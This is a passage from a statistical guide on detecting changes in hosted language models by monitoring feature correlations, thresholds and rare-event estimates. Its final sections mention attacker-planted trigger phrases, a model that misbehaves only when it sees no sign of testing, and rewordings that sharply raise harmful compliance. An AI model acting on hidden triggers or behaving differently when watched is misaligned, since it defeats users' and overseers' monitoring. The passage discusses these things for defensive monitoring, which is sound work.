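| 10,000 | 1,338 | 1,350 | 17.9 | 17.0 |
| 20,000 | 1,348 | 1,360 | 18.5 | 17.3 |
| 50,000 | 1,360 | 1,373 | 19.2 | 17.6 |

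The formula's thresholds are off by at most about 1% for the sum statistic but are 3 to 8% too low for the max statistic. The max statistic's error grows with the ARL. Gao and colleagues incorrectly give the 1% bound for both statistics.

These percentages understate the effect on false alarms. For the sum statistic, the formula's threshold for an ARL of 5,000 is slightly higher than the simulated threshold for 10,000, so an error of 1% more than doubles the time between false alarms. For the max statistic, the formula's threshold is too low. Its threshold for an ARL of 50,000 falls between the simulated thresholds for 5,000 and 10,000, and interpolation gives an actual ARL of about 7,300. At one output an hour, that means a false alarm about every ten months instead of every six years.

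The Gaussian approximation probably explains the difference. A sum over 1,225 pairs is close to Gaussian, but the largest of 1,225 values has a longer upper tail. Consistent with this, the simulated threshold for the max statistic rises by 1.85 between ARLs of 5,000 and 50,000, while the formula gives a rise of only 0.91.

The simulated thresholds are also approximate. They come from 1,000 sign-flip trials on what appears to be a single sequence, and such trials are far from independent. A 1% difference in the sum threshold could easily be due to chance.

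The formula also requires *μ* and *σ*, which depend on the correlations between the features. Estimating *σ* to within about 10% takes around 50 non-overlapping windows, or 1,000 outputs from the unchanged model if each window holds 20. An estimate of *σ* that is 10% too low would reduce an intended ARL of 50,000 to about 11,000 (calculated from the formula for the sum statistic with 50 uncorrelated features).

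### Shuffling outputs instead

For a finished record, shuffling whole outputs solves two of the problems with sign flips. It keeps the correlations between features, so the shuffled copies have the right amount of noise, and it works even if the features don't average zero. If the outputs are independent and nothing has changed, every order is equally likely, so the 1/(*q*+1) rule holds exactly for any set of features. *On High-Dimensional Change-Point Detection Based on Pairwise Distances* (Ghoshal, Banerjee and Ghosh, 2025) sets its threshold this way.

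Shuffling can by chance put most of the old outputs on one side, which resembles the change and raises the threshold. Ghoshal and colleagues calculated how often this would happen with their statistic. For a test at the 5% level, 50 observations were enough to keep it from mattering, provided the change fell between 10% and 90% of the way through the record. Their statistic is a poor choice for detecting correlation changes, because its guarantee for data with many features requires a change in the averages or the total variance. But the shuffling works with any statistic, including Li and Gao's *w*.

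Sign flips still have one advantage over shuffling when serving noise varies over time. Flipping leaves the noisy outputs in place, while shuffling spreads them through the record, so for uncorrelated features the flipped copies resemble the original more closely.

Neither shuffling single outputs nor flipping single entries preserves dependence over time. Block permutation, which cuts the record into runs of consecutive outputs and shuffles the runs, preserves much of that dependence. When each feature keeps 80% of its previous value from one output to the next, blocks of 20 outputs retain about 89% of the noise in a long record, compared with 22% for single outputs (calculated here). If the user sends a list of prompts in a fixed order, each block should contain one or more complete cycles through the list.

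Signs can also work in blocks. Hong and colleagues adapt their method to noise that is dependent within blocks, and the equivalent here would be to give each feature one random sign per block. For a pair with correlation *ρ* and blocks of *L* outputs, the noise in the copies would be

$$V_L+L\rho^2$$

where *V<sub>L</sub>* is the real noise, including dependence within a block. With *L* = 1 and independent outputs, this is *β*, the value for Li and Gao's method. Longer blocks preserve more of the dependence over time, but they also increase the false contribution from *ρ*. With blocks of 20 and a correlation of 0.5, that contribution is 5, four times the real noise for independent Gaussian outputs. Gao and colleagues' algorithm is the extreme case, in which one block covers the whole stream. Shuffling blocks of outputs has no such cost, so it seems the better choice for correlated features.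 (The formula is derived here from the definition of *w*.)

A live monitor needs artificial streams much longer than any sample the user is likely to have. The user can build them by drawing whole outputs at random, with replacement, from a large unchanged sample. Each trial should draw its own reference data, because otherwise the threshold won't account for errors in the reference correlations. Resampling this way requires no further calls to the endpoint, but it assumes that the outputs are independent.

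### Tests with a stated error rate

Some covariance tests come with their own thresholds. *Online Change-Point Detection in High-Dimensional Covariance Structure with Application to Dynamic Networks* gives an explicit expression for the ARL that also holds for non-Gaussian data. According to CRAN, the accompanying R package estimates the dependence between observations and sets the threshold for a chosen ARL.

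Bao and colleagues control a different quantity, the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Their test adds up standardized changes in a statistic based on eigenvalues. When nothing has changed, the running total behaves approximately like Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. The critical value for a given error rate is therefore the same for every data set that meets the test's assumptions, including having more reference observations than features.

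The guarantee holds only asymptotically, and error rates varied in simulations. With 100 features, 300 initial observations and a target of 5%, the recommended settings gave error rates of 6.3% for Gaussian data, 4.5% for uniform data and 8.9% for data with somewhat heavier tails. A version based on squared eigenvalues gave 12 to 17% under the same family of weights.

Controlling false alarms indefinitely also makes later changes slower to detect, because the total has to move further to trigger an alarm. With the recommended settings, a 10% rise in every variance took an average of 54 observations to detect if it came 50 observations after monitoring began, and 76 if it came after 250.

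A user who can wait for a monthly result can use a simpler method, which is to run the finished-record test once a month with 249 random shuffles and raise an alarm only when the original record scores higher than every shuffle. Each test then has a false-alarm rate of at most 0.4%, so the chance of any false alarm over twelve tests is at most 4.8%, even if the records overlap. This bound holds exactly for any number of features and any correlations among them, as long as the outputs are independent and come from one distribution when nothing has changed.

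## Non-Gaussian and heavy-tailed outputs

Most of the thresholds and sample sizes given so far are for Gaussian features, which almost never take extreme values. Features measured on a model's outputs take them much more often, which makes estimated correlations noisier. The amount of added noise depends mainly on whether different features take extreme values in the same outputs.

### Why outputs are rarely Gaussian

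Log probabilities are skewed because they can't rise above zero. Suppose a token usually has a probability of 0.99, and its score relative to the alternatives varies across a panel of prompts with a standard deviation of 1. Its log probability is typically −0.01. A score two standard deviations below average lowers it by 0.06, while a score two standard deviations above average raises it by less than 0.01. A single fixed prompt produces much less skew, because serving noise usually changes the score so little that the log probability changes almost linearly with it.

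Yes-or-no features take only two values. If half the answers contain a list, every answer lies exactly one standard deviation from the average on that feature. If only 1% contain code, the answers with code lie about ten standard deviations above the average. Word counts tend to have a long upper tail, because a model that normally writes a few hundred words will occasionally write several thousand.

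A garbled reply can be extreme on every feature at once. The kind of corrupted text that Anthropic's misconfigured servers produced in August 2025 might be unusually long, have very low log probabilities and contain words that appear in no other answer.

Simple transformations help with the first and third of these problems. A user can record the logarithm of the word count and replace log *P* with the log odds, log(*P*/(1−*P*)), which have no upper limit. No transformation helps with rare yes-or-no features, and garbled replies may still produce extreme values after a transformation.

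### Extremes in the same output

A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than in a Gaussian one. The usual example is the bell-shaped Student-t distribution, whose tails get heavier as its degrees-of-freedom parameter, *v*, gets smaller. At *v* = 5, a value more than five standard deviations from the average occurs about once in 750 observations, compared with once in 1.7 million for a Gaussian.

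One multivariate heavy-tailed model simulates an output by drawing Gaussian features and multiplying them all by a single random number *s*, which is occasionally very large. The features therefore tend to be extreme together, as they are in a garbled reply.

The noise in an estimated correlation depends on *β*, the average squared product of two standardized features. For uncorrelated features with a shared scale,

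$$\beta=\frac{E[s^4]}{(E[s^2])^2}=\frac{v-2}{v-4}$$

For uncorrelated Gaussian features *β* is 1, so this ratio is the factor by which heavy tails multiply the variance of a sample correlation. (The formula is derived here from the definition of *β*.)

| Degrees of freedom | Variance compared with Gaussian features |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1.08 times |
| 12 | 1.25 times |
| 8 | 1.5 times |
| 6 | 2 times |
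| 5 | 3 times |
| 4 or fewer | Infinite |

At *v* = 5, detecting a change of a given size therefore takes about three times as many outputs. These are large-sample values. With 20 outputs, the factor at *v* = 5 is below 2 (calculated here), because an estimated correlation can't go beyond 1 or −1. For the same reason, the estimates can still be useful where the large-sample value is infinite. They improve with more data, but more slowly than usual.

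If each feature has its own independent scale, the factor *β* is 1 however heavy the tails, as long as the variances are finite. Suppose each feature has ten times its normal spread in 1% of outputs. Then *β* is about 25 if those are the same outputs for every feature, but 1 if each feature's 1% is chosen independently. Even with independent scales, the estimates are slightly more erratic than Gaussian ones. For independent Student-t features with *v* = 5 and samples of 20, the standard deviation of a squared correlation difference is about a third higher than for Gaussian features, according to the variance expression in the proofs of Gao and colleagues.

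A single garbled reply can trigger a false alarm. Suppose a monitor tracks 50 uncorrelated features in a window of 20 outputs, and one reply is ten standard deviations above average on all of them. Every estimated correlation in the window rises from about 0 to about 0.84. With 100 reference outputs, this adds about 14,400 to the sum statistic, whose published threshold is 1,360.

### How far sign flips adapt

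Li and Gao set their threshold using random sign flips. These flips leave *β* unchanged, because a garbled reply is just as extreme in the flipped copies as in the original record. For uncorrelated features with a shared Student-t scale, the flips don't alter the joint distribution, so the false-alarm rate with 30 copies stays at 1/31 for any value of *v*.

A threshold calculated for Gaussian data has no such protection. The sum threshold of 1,360 is only 11% above the average noise of about 1,225. At *v* = 18 the variance factor is already 1.14, which would raise the average noise to about the threshold and cause constant false alarms.

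Adapting to the noise prevents false alarms but doesn't restore lost sensitivity. For a change halfway through a record of 1,000 outputs with 100 features, the smallest detectable change in a single correlation rises from about 0.3 for Gaussian features to at least 0.5 for features with a shared scale and *v* = 5 (calculated here).

Sign flips also have three weaknesses with non-Gaussian data, the first of which is skewness. Two features with long upper tails can produce large positive products without negative ones of the same size, whereas the flipped copies contain both in equal numbers. For two independent exponential features, a correlation estimated from 100 outputs has a skewness of 0.4 in the original data and zero in the copies (calculated here). The copies still match the original data's average noise if the user first subtracts each feature's mean, so the effect on the threshold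 is probably modest.

A single noisy pair can also raise the threshold for every other pair. If two yes-or-no features are both "yes" in the same 1% of outputs, their *β* is about 98. This pair alone would raise the threshold from about 11 to well over 98, so changes in other pairs would go unnoticed. Dividing each pair's *w* by its own average in the copies would largely fix this.

In the live version, every trial flips the signs of the same sequence of observations, so no trial can contain an output more extreme than those in the sequence. The threshold for an ARL of 50,000 depends on outputs so extreme that they occur only once in tens of thousands. A sequence of 1,000 will probably contain none of them, and the threshold will then be too low. If it does contain one, the threshold may be far too high.

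### Student-t results for finished records

Li and Gao tested their location procedure on Student-t data with *v* = 5, although their theorems require tails at least as light as a Gaussian's. They don't state whether the features shared a scale. Each record had 100 observations of 500 features, and every correlation rose from 0 to 0.5. The table shows the average estimated position of this change as a fraction of the record, with the standard deviation in brackets.

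| Method and data | True position 0.5 | True position 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Gao, Gaussian | 0.522 (0.031) | 0.699 (0.024) |
| Li and Gao, Student-t | 0.528 (0.113) | 0.636 (0.150) |
| Dette and colleagues, Gaussian | 0.483 (0.120) | 0.536 (0.194) |
| Dette and colleagues, Student-t | 0.055 (0.129) | 0.037 (0.095) |

Li and Gao describe their estimator as robust to non-Gaussian data. The average estimate supports this when the change is in the middle of the record, but the mean squared error was about nine times as high as for Gaussian data. For a change 0.7 of the way through the record, the error was more than forty times as high, and the average estimate was too early. Heavier tails should strengthen the location statistic's bias toward the middle of the record, which doesn't shift the average estimate when the true change is also there.

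The figure of 0.055 for Dette and colleagues probably reflects a failure to select any entries. Their method also tracks each feature's variance, and heavy tails make estimated variances very noisy. A single threshold high enough to exclude that noise could also exclude every correlation. The location statistic would then be zero at every split, and software searching for the maximum would typically return the first split. If so, a user would notice that the method had selected nothing and wouldn't trust the date.

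The appendix also has Student-t results for features with unequal variances. They match the equal-variance results to within rounding for all three methods tested, although two of those methods depend on the variances. Both sets of results appear to come from the same simulation runs, so the second set adds no further evidence.

These results are weak evidence about detection. The location threshold is a percentile of the flipped values, which a few extreme values barely affect, but the detection threshold is the largest flipped value, so a single extreme value can raise it. The detection tests in the main text used only Gaussian data, and the appendix gives no false-alarm rate for heavy-tailed data. It is also unknown how often the test would find a real change in such data.

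### Student-t results for live streams

Gao and colleagues also simulated Student-t data with *v* = 5, but they report the delays only in plots. The table compares the highest values on the plots' delay axes, which give a rough upper limit for the longest delays. In the first four rows, the Gaussian figures are for correlations that rose to 0.5, but they don't give the size of the rise for the corresponding Student-t plots, so the comparison is approximate.

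| Change | Features | Gaussian axis limit | Student-t axis limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correlations rise from 0 | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| All correlations rise from 0 | 100 | 50 | 120 |
| Correlations rise from 0 among half the features | 50 | 80 | 1,500 |
| Correlations rise from 0 among half the features | 100 | 70 | 600 |
| Half the features lose correlations of 0.3 and the other half gain correlations of 0.5 | Not given | 140 | 1,600 |

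On Student-t data, the delays were very long in the last row, where the features were already correlated before the change, and also for 50 initially uncorrelated features when the change involved only half of them. Gao and colleagues mention only the first exception when they call the performance "strong and robust". At one output an hour, 1,500 outputs take about two months to collect.

This is probably because one output with a very large scale raises all 1,225 squared differences together, so the noise doesn't average out in the sum. If the features share a scale, the sum threshold for an ARL of 100,000 is about 7,000 by a rough calculation, roughly five times the Gaussian value. In a full window of 20, a rise to 0.5 in every correlation adds about 5,100 to the sum. The same rise among half the features adds only about 1,250, which is too little to reach the threshold unless the window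 is unusually noisy.

### Moments and the average run length formula

Statisticians describe how heavy a tail is by which moments are finite. A feature's *k*th moment, or moment of order *k*, is the average of its *k*th power. A Student-t distribution with *v* degrees of freedom has finite moments only below order *v*, so at *v* = 5 the fourth moment is finite and the eighth is not.

The theorem behind Gao and colleagues' ARL formula assumes finite fourth moments. But the formula uses the variance of the monitoring statistic, and their expression for that variance contains *E*[(*x<sub>i</sub>x<sub>j</sub>*)<sup>4</sup>]. At *v* = 5, this term is finite for independent features, where it is the product of two fourth moments, but infinite for features with a shared scale, where it behaves like an eighth moment. The assumption is therefore too weak for features with a shared scale, which is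 also the case where heavy tails cause the most problems.

The real variance is finite, because estimated correlations always lie between −1 and 1. The derivation gives an infinite variance because it treats each feature's standard deviation as known instead of estimating it from the window. A user could estimate the variance from unchanged outputs and use it in the formula, but the formula also treats the statistic as Gaussian. With a shared scale, the statistic's upper tail would be much longer than a Gaussian's, so the true ARL could be far shorter than the calculated one.

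### Ranks, spatial signs and caps

It's also possible to limit the influence of extreme outputs before computing any correlations. There are three common ways to do this:

- **Capping** replaces any standardized value beyond a set limit, such as 3 or −3, with the limit itself.
- **Rank correlation** replaces each value with its rank among the outputs and then correlates the ranks.
- **Spatial signs** divide each standardized feature vector by its length, so that every output has the same overall size.

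The next table applies each of them to the garbled reply described earlier, which was ten standard deviations above average on all 50 features. The published threshold is about 135 above the average noise. (All the figures are calculated here.)

| Treatment | Correlation caused by one garbled reply in 20 | Added to the sum statistic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 14,400 |
| Capping at 3 standard deviations | 0.32 | 2,100 |
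| Ranks | 0.14 | 420 |
| Spatial signs | 0.05 | 50 |

Capping and ranks greatly reduce the reply's effect, but it would still set off the alarm at the same threshold. Only spatial signs bring the effect below the margin, because dividing each vector by its length completely removes a shared scale. After this division, Gaussian and Student-t features with the same correlations have identical distributions.

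Spatial signs also have drawbacks. If one feature is extreme, dividing by the length shrinks that output's other features almost to zero, so it makes sense to cap individual features first. The division also distorts correlations, especially when there are few features. With two features, a correlation of 0.6 becomes 0.33. A monitor can still detect a change in the distorted values, but the user can't read them as ordinary correlations.

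When the data are Gaussian, a test for a weak correlation needs only about 10% more outputs with ranks than with ordinary correlation, by a standard result. With ranks, the variance factor for uncorrelated features with symmetric distributions can't exceed 1.8, however heavy the tails. Ranks are evenly spaced, so they also remove skewness from each feature, which makes sign flips more accurate. However, they discard how extreme an output is, so they can miss an update that affects only the size of the most extreme values. They also don't help with yes-or-no features, whose rank correlation equals their ordinary correlation.

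Capping is the easiest to explain and keeps the original units, but the user has to choose the limits. Low limits hide changes among long answers, and high ones leave garbled replies uncapped. The user should set the limits from the reference data and then keep them fixed, because otherwise an update could change them.

### Recent robust tests

Neither correlation method uses ranks or spatial signs, and recent work on robust change detection mostly concerns changes in something other than correlations. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection and Inference for High-Dimensional Distributions* (Zhao and Feng, 2026) uses ranks to compare each feature's own distribution before and after every candidate split. The test does not require finite moments. It has a sum version for changes in many features, a max version for changes in a few, and a version that combines the two.

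The test would miss the change in the earlier example, where long answers stopped containing lists, because neither feature's own distribution changed. But it could detect a change in a feature's average or spread, which a correlation test misses because it standardizes each feature, so the two tests would work well together.

Zhao and Feng's calibration would also suit a correlation test. They found that their large-sample thresholds could give noticeably wrong error rates at moderate sample sizes, so they calibrate by shuffling whole observations instead. They compute the sum statistic, the max statistic and the combination of the two for the original order and for every shuffle. This accounts for running two tests at once, which Gao and colleagues' combined monitor doesn't do.

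Some rank-based work does address dependence between features. Zhao and Feng list a 2014 method by Bücher and colleagues among those for a fixed or moderate number of features. It looks for changes in the copula, which is what remains of a joint distribution after removing each feature's own distribution.

For live data, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination*, study changes in averages. In their model, up to a share *ε* of observations can come from any distribution at all, as garbled replies might. They prove that contamination sets a limit on what any detector can find. If the uncontaminated data have finite moments up to order *m*, a change smaller than roughly

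$$\varepsilon^{\,1-1/m}$$

can't be detected reliably, however long the monitor runs. For moderate changes above that limit, heavy tails alone don't alter how the delay grows. It is proportional to one over the square of the change, as it is for light tails, apart from logarithmic factors.

A correlation is an average of products, so this result gives a rough idea of what is possible for one pair of features. With a shared scale and *v* = 5, the products have finite moments only below order 2.5. If 1% of outputs are garbled, the limit is then about 0.01<sup>0.6</sup>, or 0.06, multiplied by a constant that the theory leaves open. For independent scales it would be about 0.025. (Both figures are calculated here.)

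Tang and colleagues also have a version for many features, but it assumes that the uncontaminated features are independent of one another, which a correlation monitor can't assume.

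## Updates that alter only rare outputs

An update can matter even if it alters only a small fraction of outputs. A provider might change how the model answers questions about one medicine, or a fault might corrupt one reply in a hundred. Such an update may affect many features and may have happened months ago, but ordinary outputs still far outnumber the altered ones. It differs from a sparse change, which affects only a few correlations but can do so in every output, and which the max statistic is designed to catch. It also differs from a change late in a finished record, where the user has collected few outputs since the update.

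### How a small share of new outputs moves the correlations

Suppose that after an update a share *e* of outputs comes from a new distribution, with averages *μ*<sub>1</sub> and covariance matrix Σ<sub>1</sub>. The rest still come from the old one, with averages *μ*<sub>0</sub> and covariance matrix Σ<sub>0</sub>. The covariance matrix of the mixture is

$$\Sigma_e=(1-e)\Sigma_0+e\,\Sigma_1+e(1-e)(\mu_1-\mu_0)(\mu_1-\mu_0)^{\top}$$

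As in the earlier example of recipes and factual questions, the last term arises because the two groups have different averages. Subtracting Σ<sub>0</sub> gives the change:

$$\Sigma_e-\Sigma_0=e\left[\Sigma_1-\Sigma_0+(1-e)(\mu_1-\mu_0)(\mu_1-\mu_0)^{\top}\right]$$

When *e* is small, the bracket hardly depends on it, so the covariances change in proportion to *e*. The standard deviations also change in proportion to *e*, and therefore the correlations do too. Both of the monitor's statistics use squared differences between correlations, which shrink in proportion to *e*². The formula of Gao and colleagues gives the delay as the threshold divided by the squared change, so the delay grows in proportion to 1/*e*².

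Take two uncorrelated features with a standard deviation of 1, and suppose that both jump to exactly 5 standard deviations above average in the altered outputs. Their covariance becomes 25*e*(1−*e*) and each variance becomes (1−*e*)(1+25*e*), so their correlation is

$$\rho_e=\frac{25e}{1+25e}$$

The table uses an illustrative threshold of 18 for the max statistic. (The figures in this section are calculated here unless a source is named.)

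| | 1 output in 100 altered | 1 output in 1,000 altered |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation after the update | 0.20 | 0.024 |
| Average wait for the first altered output | 100 outputs | 1,000 outputs |
| Delay of the max statistic | 450 outputs | 30,000 outputs |

At one output an hour, the two delays are 19 days and about three and a half years.

Even these delays assume more data than may be available. The formula requires a window at least as long as the delay (450 or 30,000 outputs) and far more reference outputs than the window contains. With 1,000 reference outputs, the shorter delay rises from 450 to about 820. With 450 or fewer reference outputs, the expected signal never reaches the threshold. The threshold is close to the 17.9 that Gao and colleagues obtained for an ARL of 10,000, with 50 features and a window of only 20. A monitor with that ARL would typically raise about three false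 alarms in 30,000 outputs, so a correct alarm after that delay would be very weak evidence of an update.

In this example, monitoring correlations still requires fewer outputs than monitoring averages, because multiplying two extreme values gives the altered outputs more weight. If 1% of outputs are altered, each feature's average rises by only 0.05, and a monitor of averages with the same threshold would need about 7,200 outputs to detect the update.

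Protecting the monitor against garbled replies removes most of that advantage. Capping both features at 3 standard deviations lowers the new correlation from 0.20 to about 0.08 and lengthens the delay from 450 outputs to about 2,600. Replacing values with ranks lowers the correlation to 0.03 and lengthens the delay to about 20,000 outputs. The first sign of a rare update can look identical to a single garbled reply, so a user who caps or ranks the features should keep a separate record of extreme outputs.

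### Recognizing the altered outputs

If an update alters a fraction *e* of outputs, a detector that can tell an altered output from an ordinary one will find the first after 1/*e* outputs on average. A detector that waits for three before raising an alarm needs 3/*e* outputs on average, which is 300 if 1% are altered and 3,000 if 0.1% are.

Page's CUSUM behaves this way when it has the correct distributions. Suppose the altered outputs in the example have a mean of 5 and the same spread as ordinary outputs, whose mean is 0. If 1% of outputs are altered, each altered output adds about 20 to the running total on average. A threshold of 9.2 guarantees an ARL of at least 10,000, so the first altered output will usually set off the alarm. The same is true at 0.1%, where an altered output adds about 18.

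The 1/*e* rule depends on the altered outputs being easy to recognize. If the two features rose by only 1 standard deviation in 1% of outputs, most altered outputs would look ordinary. Even the ideal CUSUM would then need roughly 30,000 outputs for the same ARL, and the max statistic would need nearly 190,000. So the best way to detect updates that alter few outputs is often to measure a better feature, such as whether an answer recommends a particular product, rather than to run a better test on the old features.

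### Counting joint extremes

A user who doesn't know what the altered outputs will look like can count the outputs that are extreme on both of two features. The user sets a limit for each feature from the reference data, marks every output that exceeds both limits, and runs a CUSUM on the marks. How well this works depends on how often ordinary outputs exceed both limits. The delays below assume that every altered output exceeds both limits, that the CUSUM uses the correct rate of marked outputs after the update, and that its threshold guarantees an ARL of at least 10,000.

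| Ordinary outputs beyond both limits | Delay, 1 in 100 altered | Delay, 1 in 1,000 altered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 160 outputs | 2,500 outputs |
| 1 in 10,000 | 250 outputs | 5,600 outputs |
| 1 in 1,000 | 560 outputs | 24,000 outputs |

Counting the outputs that are extreme on both features is a large improvement over monitoring correlations only if such outputs were much rarer before the update than the altered outputs are after it. If the features are independent and Gaussian, only about two outputs in a million are more than 3 standard deviations above the mean on both. Real features tend to be extreme together more often, which would slow detection by both counting and correlations.

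With 50 features there are 1,225 pairs to count, and the threshold has to allow for all of them. It may be simpler to count outputs in which at least three features exceed their limits.

### Measuring dependence in the tails

Statisticians who study floods and market crashes have a standard measure of whether two quantities are extreme together. The coefficient of tail dependence is

$$\chi=\lim_{u\to1}\Pr\{F_X(X)>u\mid F_Y(Y)>u\}$$

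where *F<sub>X</sub>* and *F<sub>Y</sub>* convert each value to its position in its own distribution, from 0 to 1. In words, *χ* is the chance that one feature is extreme given that the other is, as the definition of "extreme" gets stricter. In practice the user has to stop at some cutoff, and the choice matters a great deal for rare updates. In the example with 1% of outputs altered, the probability at the top-1% cutoff rises from 0.01 to nearly 1. At the top-10% cutoff it rises only from 0.10 to 0.18, because ordinary outputs dominate the top tenth. But a window of 1,000 outputs contains only ten values in the top 1% of each feature, so strict cutoffs need long windows.

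In *MOPED*, McGonigle, Pawley and colleagues (2025) test for change points using a related measure for many features at once. They put every feature on a common heavy-tailed scale, then keep only the observations with the longest feature vectors. For each pair of features, they average the product of the two values divided by the squared length of the vector. They compare these averages between two adjacent windows, slide the windows along the record, and look for peaks in the difference. They set the threshold by shuffling the observations.

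The statistic peaked clearly at both true changes in a simulated record of 7,000 observations on two variables, with windows of 1,000 and the top 10% kept. The method can also find changes in tail dependence when the ordinary correlations stay the same. However, it needs a full window of outputs after a model update, and it assumes that each feature's own distribution stays fixed. An update that creates new extreme values breaks that assumption, so an alarm might reflect those values and not a change in tail dependence.

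### Choosing prompts that bring out the behavior

The share *e* depends on the prompts as well as on the model. In the example, switching from a panel where the update alters 0.1% of outputs to one where it alters 1% would cut the max statistic's delay from 30,000 outputs to 450. No statistic on the original panel would shorten the delay as much unless it could distinguish altered outputs from unaltered ones.

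Small changes in the wording of a harmful request can change the probability that a model complies by orders of magnitude. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had the chatbot Grok-3 write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, then estimated how often several models would comply. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, rewording raised the estimate for Microsoft's model Phi-4 from about one in a million to 0.19. A panel should therefore include several wordings of each sensitive request.

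They also sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests at a temperature of 1. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once, always choosing the highest-scoring token, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them across the 10,000 samples. Some of that increase could come from mistakes by the model that judged the answers. If the judge wrongly called one safe answer in 10,000 harmful, 63% of the requests that the model always answered safely would appear to have at least one harmful answer. A steady rate of judging errors matters less for detecting updates, because it is the same before and after an update.

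The user can also find the most informative prompts by experiment. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled answer to it has a given behavior. They convert each probability *p* to a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), and find that the highest scores follow an approximately straight line:

$$\log \Pr(\text{score}>\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

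Fitting the line to the ten highest scores in a small test gives a forecast for a much larger number of prompts. For dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of the forecasts made from 900 prompts were within a factor of ten of the actual highest elicitation probability among 90,000 prompts. Across all test sizes and models for that task, 72% of forecasts were that close.

They suggest using the highest elicitation probability as a running measure of how close a deployed model is to an unwanted behavior. A forecast that is typically off by a factor of several is too imprecise to detect moderate changes from an update. It seems better to use the initial test to find prompts with high elicitation probabilities and then keep sampling those prompts. Detecting a rise from 1% to 3% on such a prompt takes about 770 answers before the update and another 770 after it, with a 5% false-alarm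 rate and an 80% chance of detection. Detecting a tripling from 1 in 100,000 would take about 785,000 answers each time.

### Estimating how often a rare behavior occurs

Researchers have recently developed ways to estimate the probability of a very rare behavior without waiting for it to appear by chance. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) describe the field as "still in its infancy" in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*. Most of its methods need access that users of a hosted model don't have.

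Wu and Hilton (2024) published an early benchmark in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They fed random text from eight distributions, such as Spanish words or fragments of Python code, to three small language models with one, two and four layers. For each model and distribution, they chose 256 tokens that the model would rank first with a probability between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They established the true probabilities with 4.3 billion random inputs, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

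Their most accurate methods used importance sampling. This draws inputs *x* from a distribution *q* that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the difference from the original distribution *p*:

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}(\text{rare output})=E_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf 1\{\text{rare output}\}\right]$$

Activation extrapolation instead fits a distribution to the model's internal values or scores and extends it into the tail, so it needs no example of the rare output. It did worse than importance sampling but better than simple counting. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found on the same benchmark that the importance sampling methods often gave estimates of exactly zero for the rarest tokens, because they never found an input that produced them. The main extrapolation method tended to overestimate. A consistent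 overestimate might largely cancel out in a comparison between a model and its earlier version, but two estimates of zero give almost no information about an update.

Angell and colleagues later applied similar ideas to whole answers. To estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer, they shift the internal values of a copy toward harmful answers, sample from that copy, and reweight the results. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The comparison is weak at that level because the 10,000 direct samples would contain one harmful answer on average.

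*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of rare outputs without an altered copy of the model. The method pauses the model partway through many answers, groups the partial answers by their internal representations, and continues more of those in underrepresented groups. It then adjusts the answers' weights in the estimate to keep it unbiased. For toxic stories with a probability of 1.24 in 100,000, the best version was 2.16 times as efficient as direct sampling. Even so, the standard deviation of its estimates over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each was larger than that probability, so comparing one run before an update with one run after it couldn't reliably reveal a doubling.

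All these methods need the model's weights or internal values. One exception is RARETRAP, by Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, which needs only prompts and responses. It works in four steps:

1. Turn random numbers into prompts, using the token embeddings of a separate open model.
2. Score how severe each response is, for example by its length.
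3. Keep the prompts with the most severe responses, and generate variations that are at least as severe.
4. Repeat until enough responses reach the target severity, then multiply the shares kept at each round.

If each of three rounds kept 10% of the prompts and 20% of the final set reached the target, the estimated probability would be 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. Eshra and colleagues used this method to estimate the probability of extremely long responses from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and report that as few as 200 evaluations can be enough.

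The resulting probability applies only to these artificial prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating it as a rate in real use. This matters less for a monitor, which can keep the same prompt distribution and compare estimates over time. The study compared different models rather than one endpoint over time, however, so a monitor would first have to measure how much repeated estimates normally vary on an unchanged endpoint. The method also assumes that the same prompt always gets the same response, which is only approximately true of hosted models, even at temperature zero.

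### Triggers that the prompts never contain

Some updates change the model's behavior only when a prompt contains a particular trigger, such as a secret phrase planted by an attacker. If the old and new systems give the same distribution of answers to every prompt the user sends, any test based on those answers will raise an alarm exactly as often as it would have without the update. Collecting more answers to the same prompts wouldn't help, and neither would using tail statistics.

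Searching for the trigger may also be infeasible. RARETRAP searches for severe behavior by working up from milder versions, but a secret phrase may have no effect until every word is right. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but anyone who knows how the model works can calculate the probability of that hash by treating hashes as random. A user of a hosted model doesn't have that knowledge. Wu and Hilton also discuss a model that looks for signs of testing and misbehaves only in real use. Any panel that the model could recognize would miss this misbehavior.

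New prompts are more useful than repeated ones for detecting updates whose triggers occur in ordinary requests. If one request in 10,000 contains the trigger, a fixed panel of 1,000 randomly chosen requests has about a 90% chance of containing none, in which case it will never detect the update. Drawing a new request for each output would include the trigger once per 10,000 outputs on average. All the requests should come from the same large, fixed collection so that the mix of prompts stays constant.

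If a user draws 3,000 fresh prompts at random from a collection and none produces an altered answer, the user can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 prompts in that collection would produce one. This assumes that the user would recognize an altered answer on sight. It also doesn't cover prompts outside the collection, where an attacker would be most likely to hide a trigger.

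## How other tests for changes in hosted models compare

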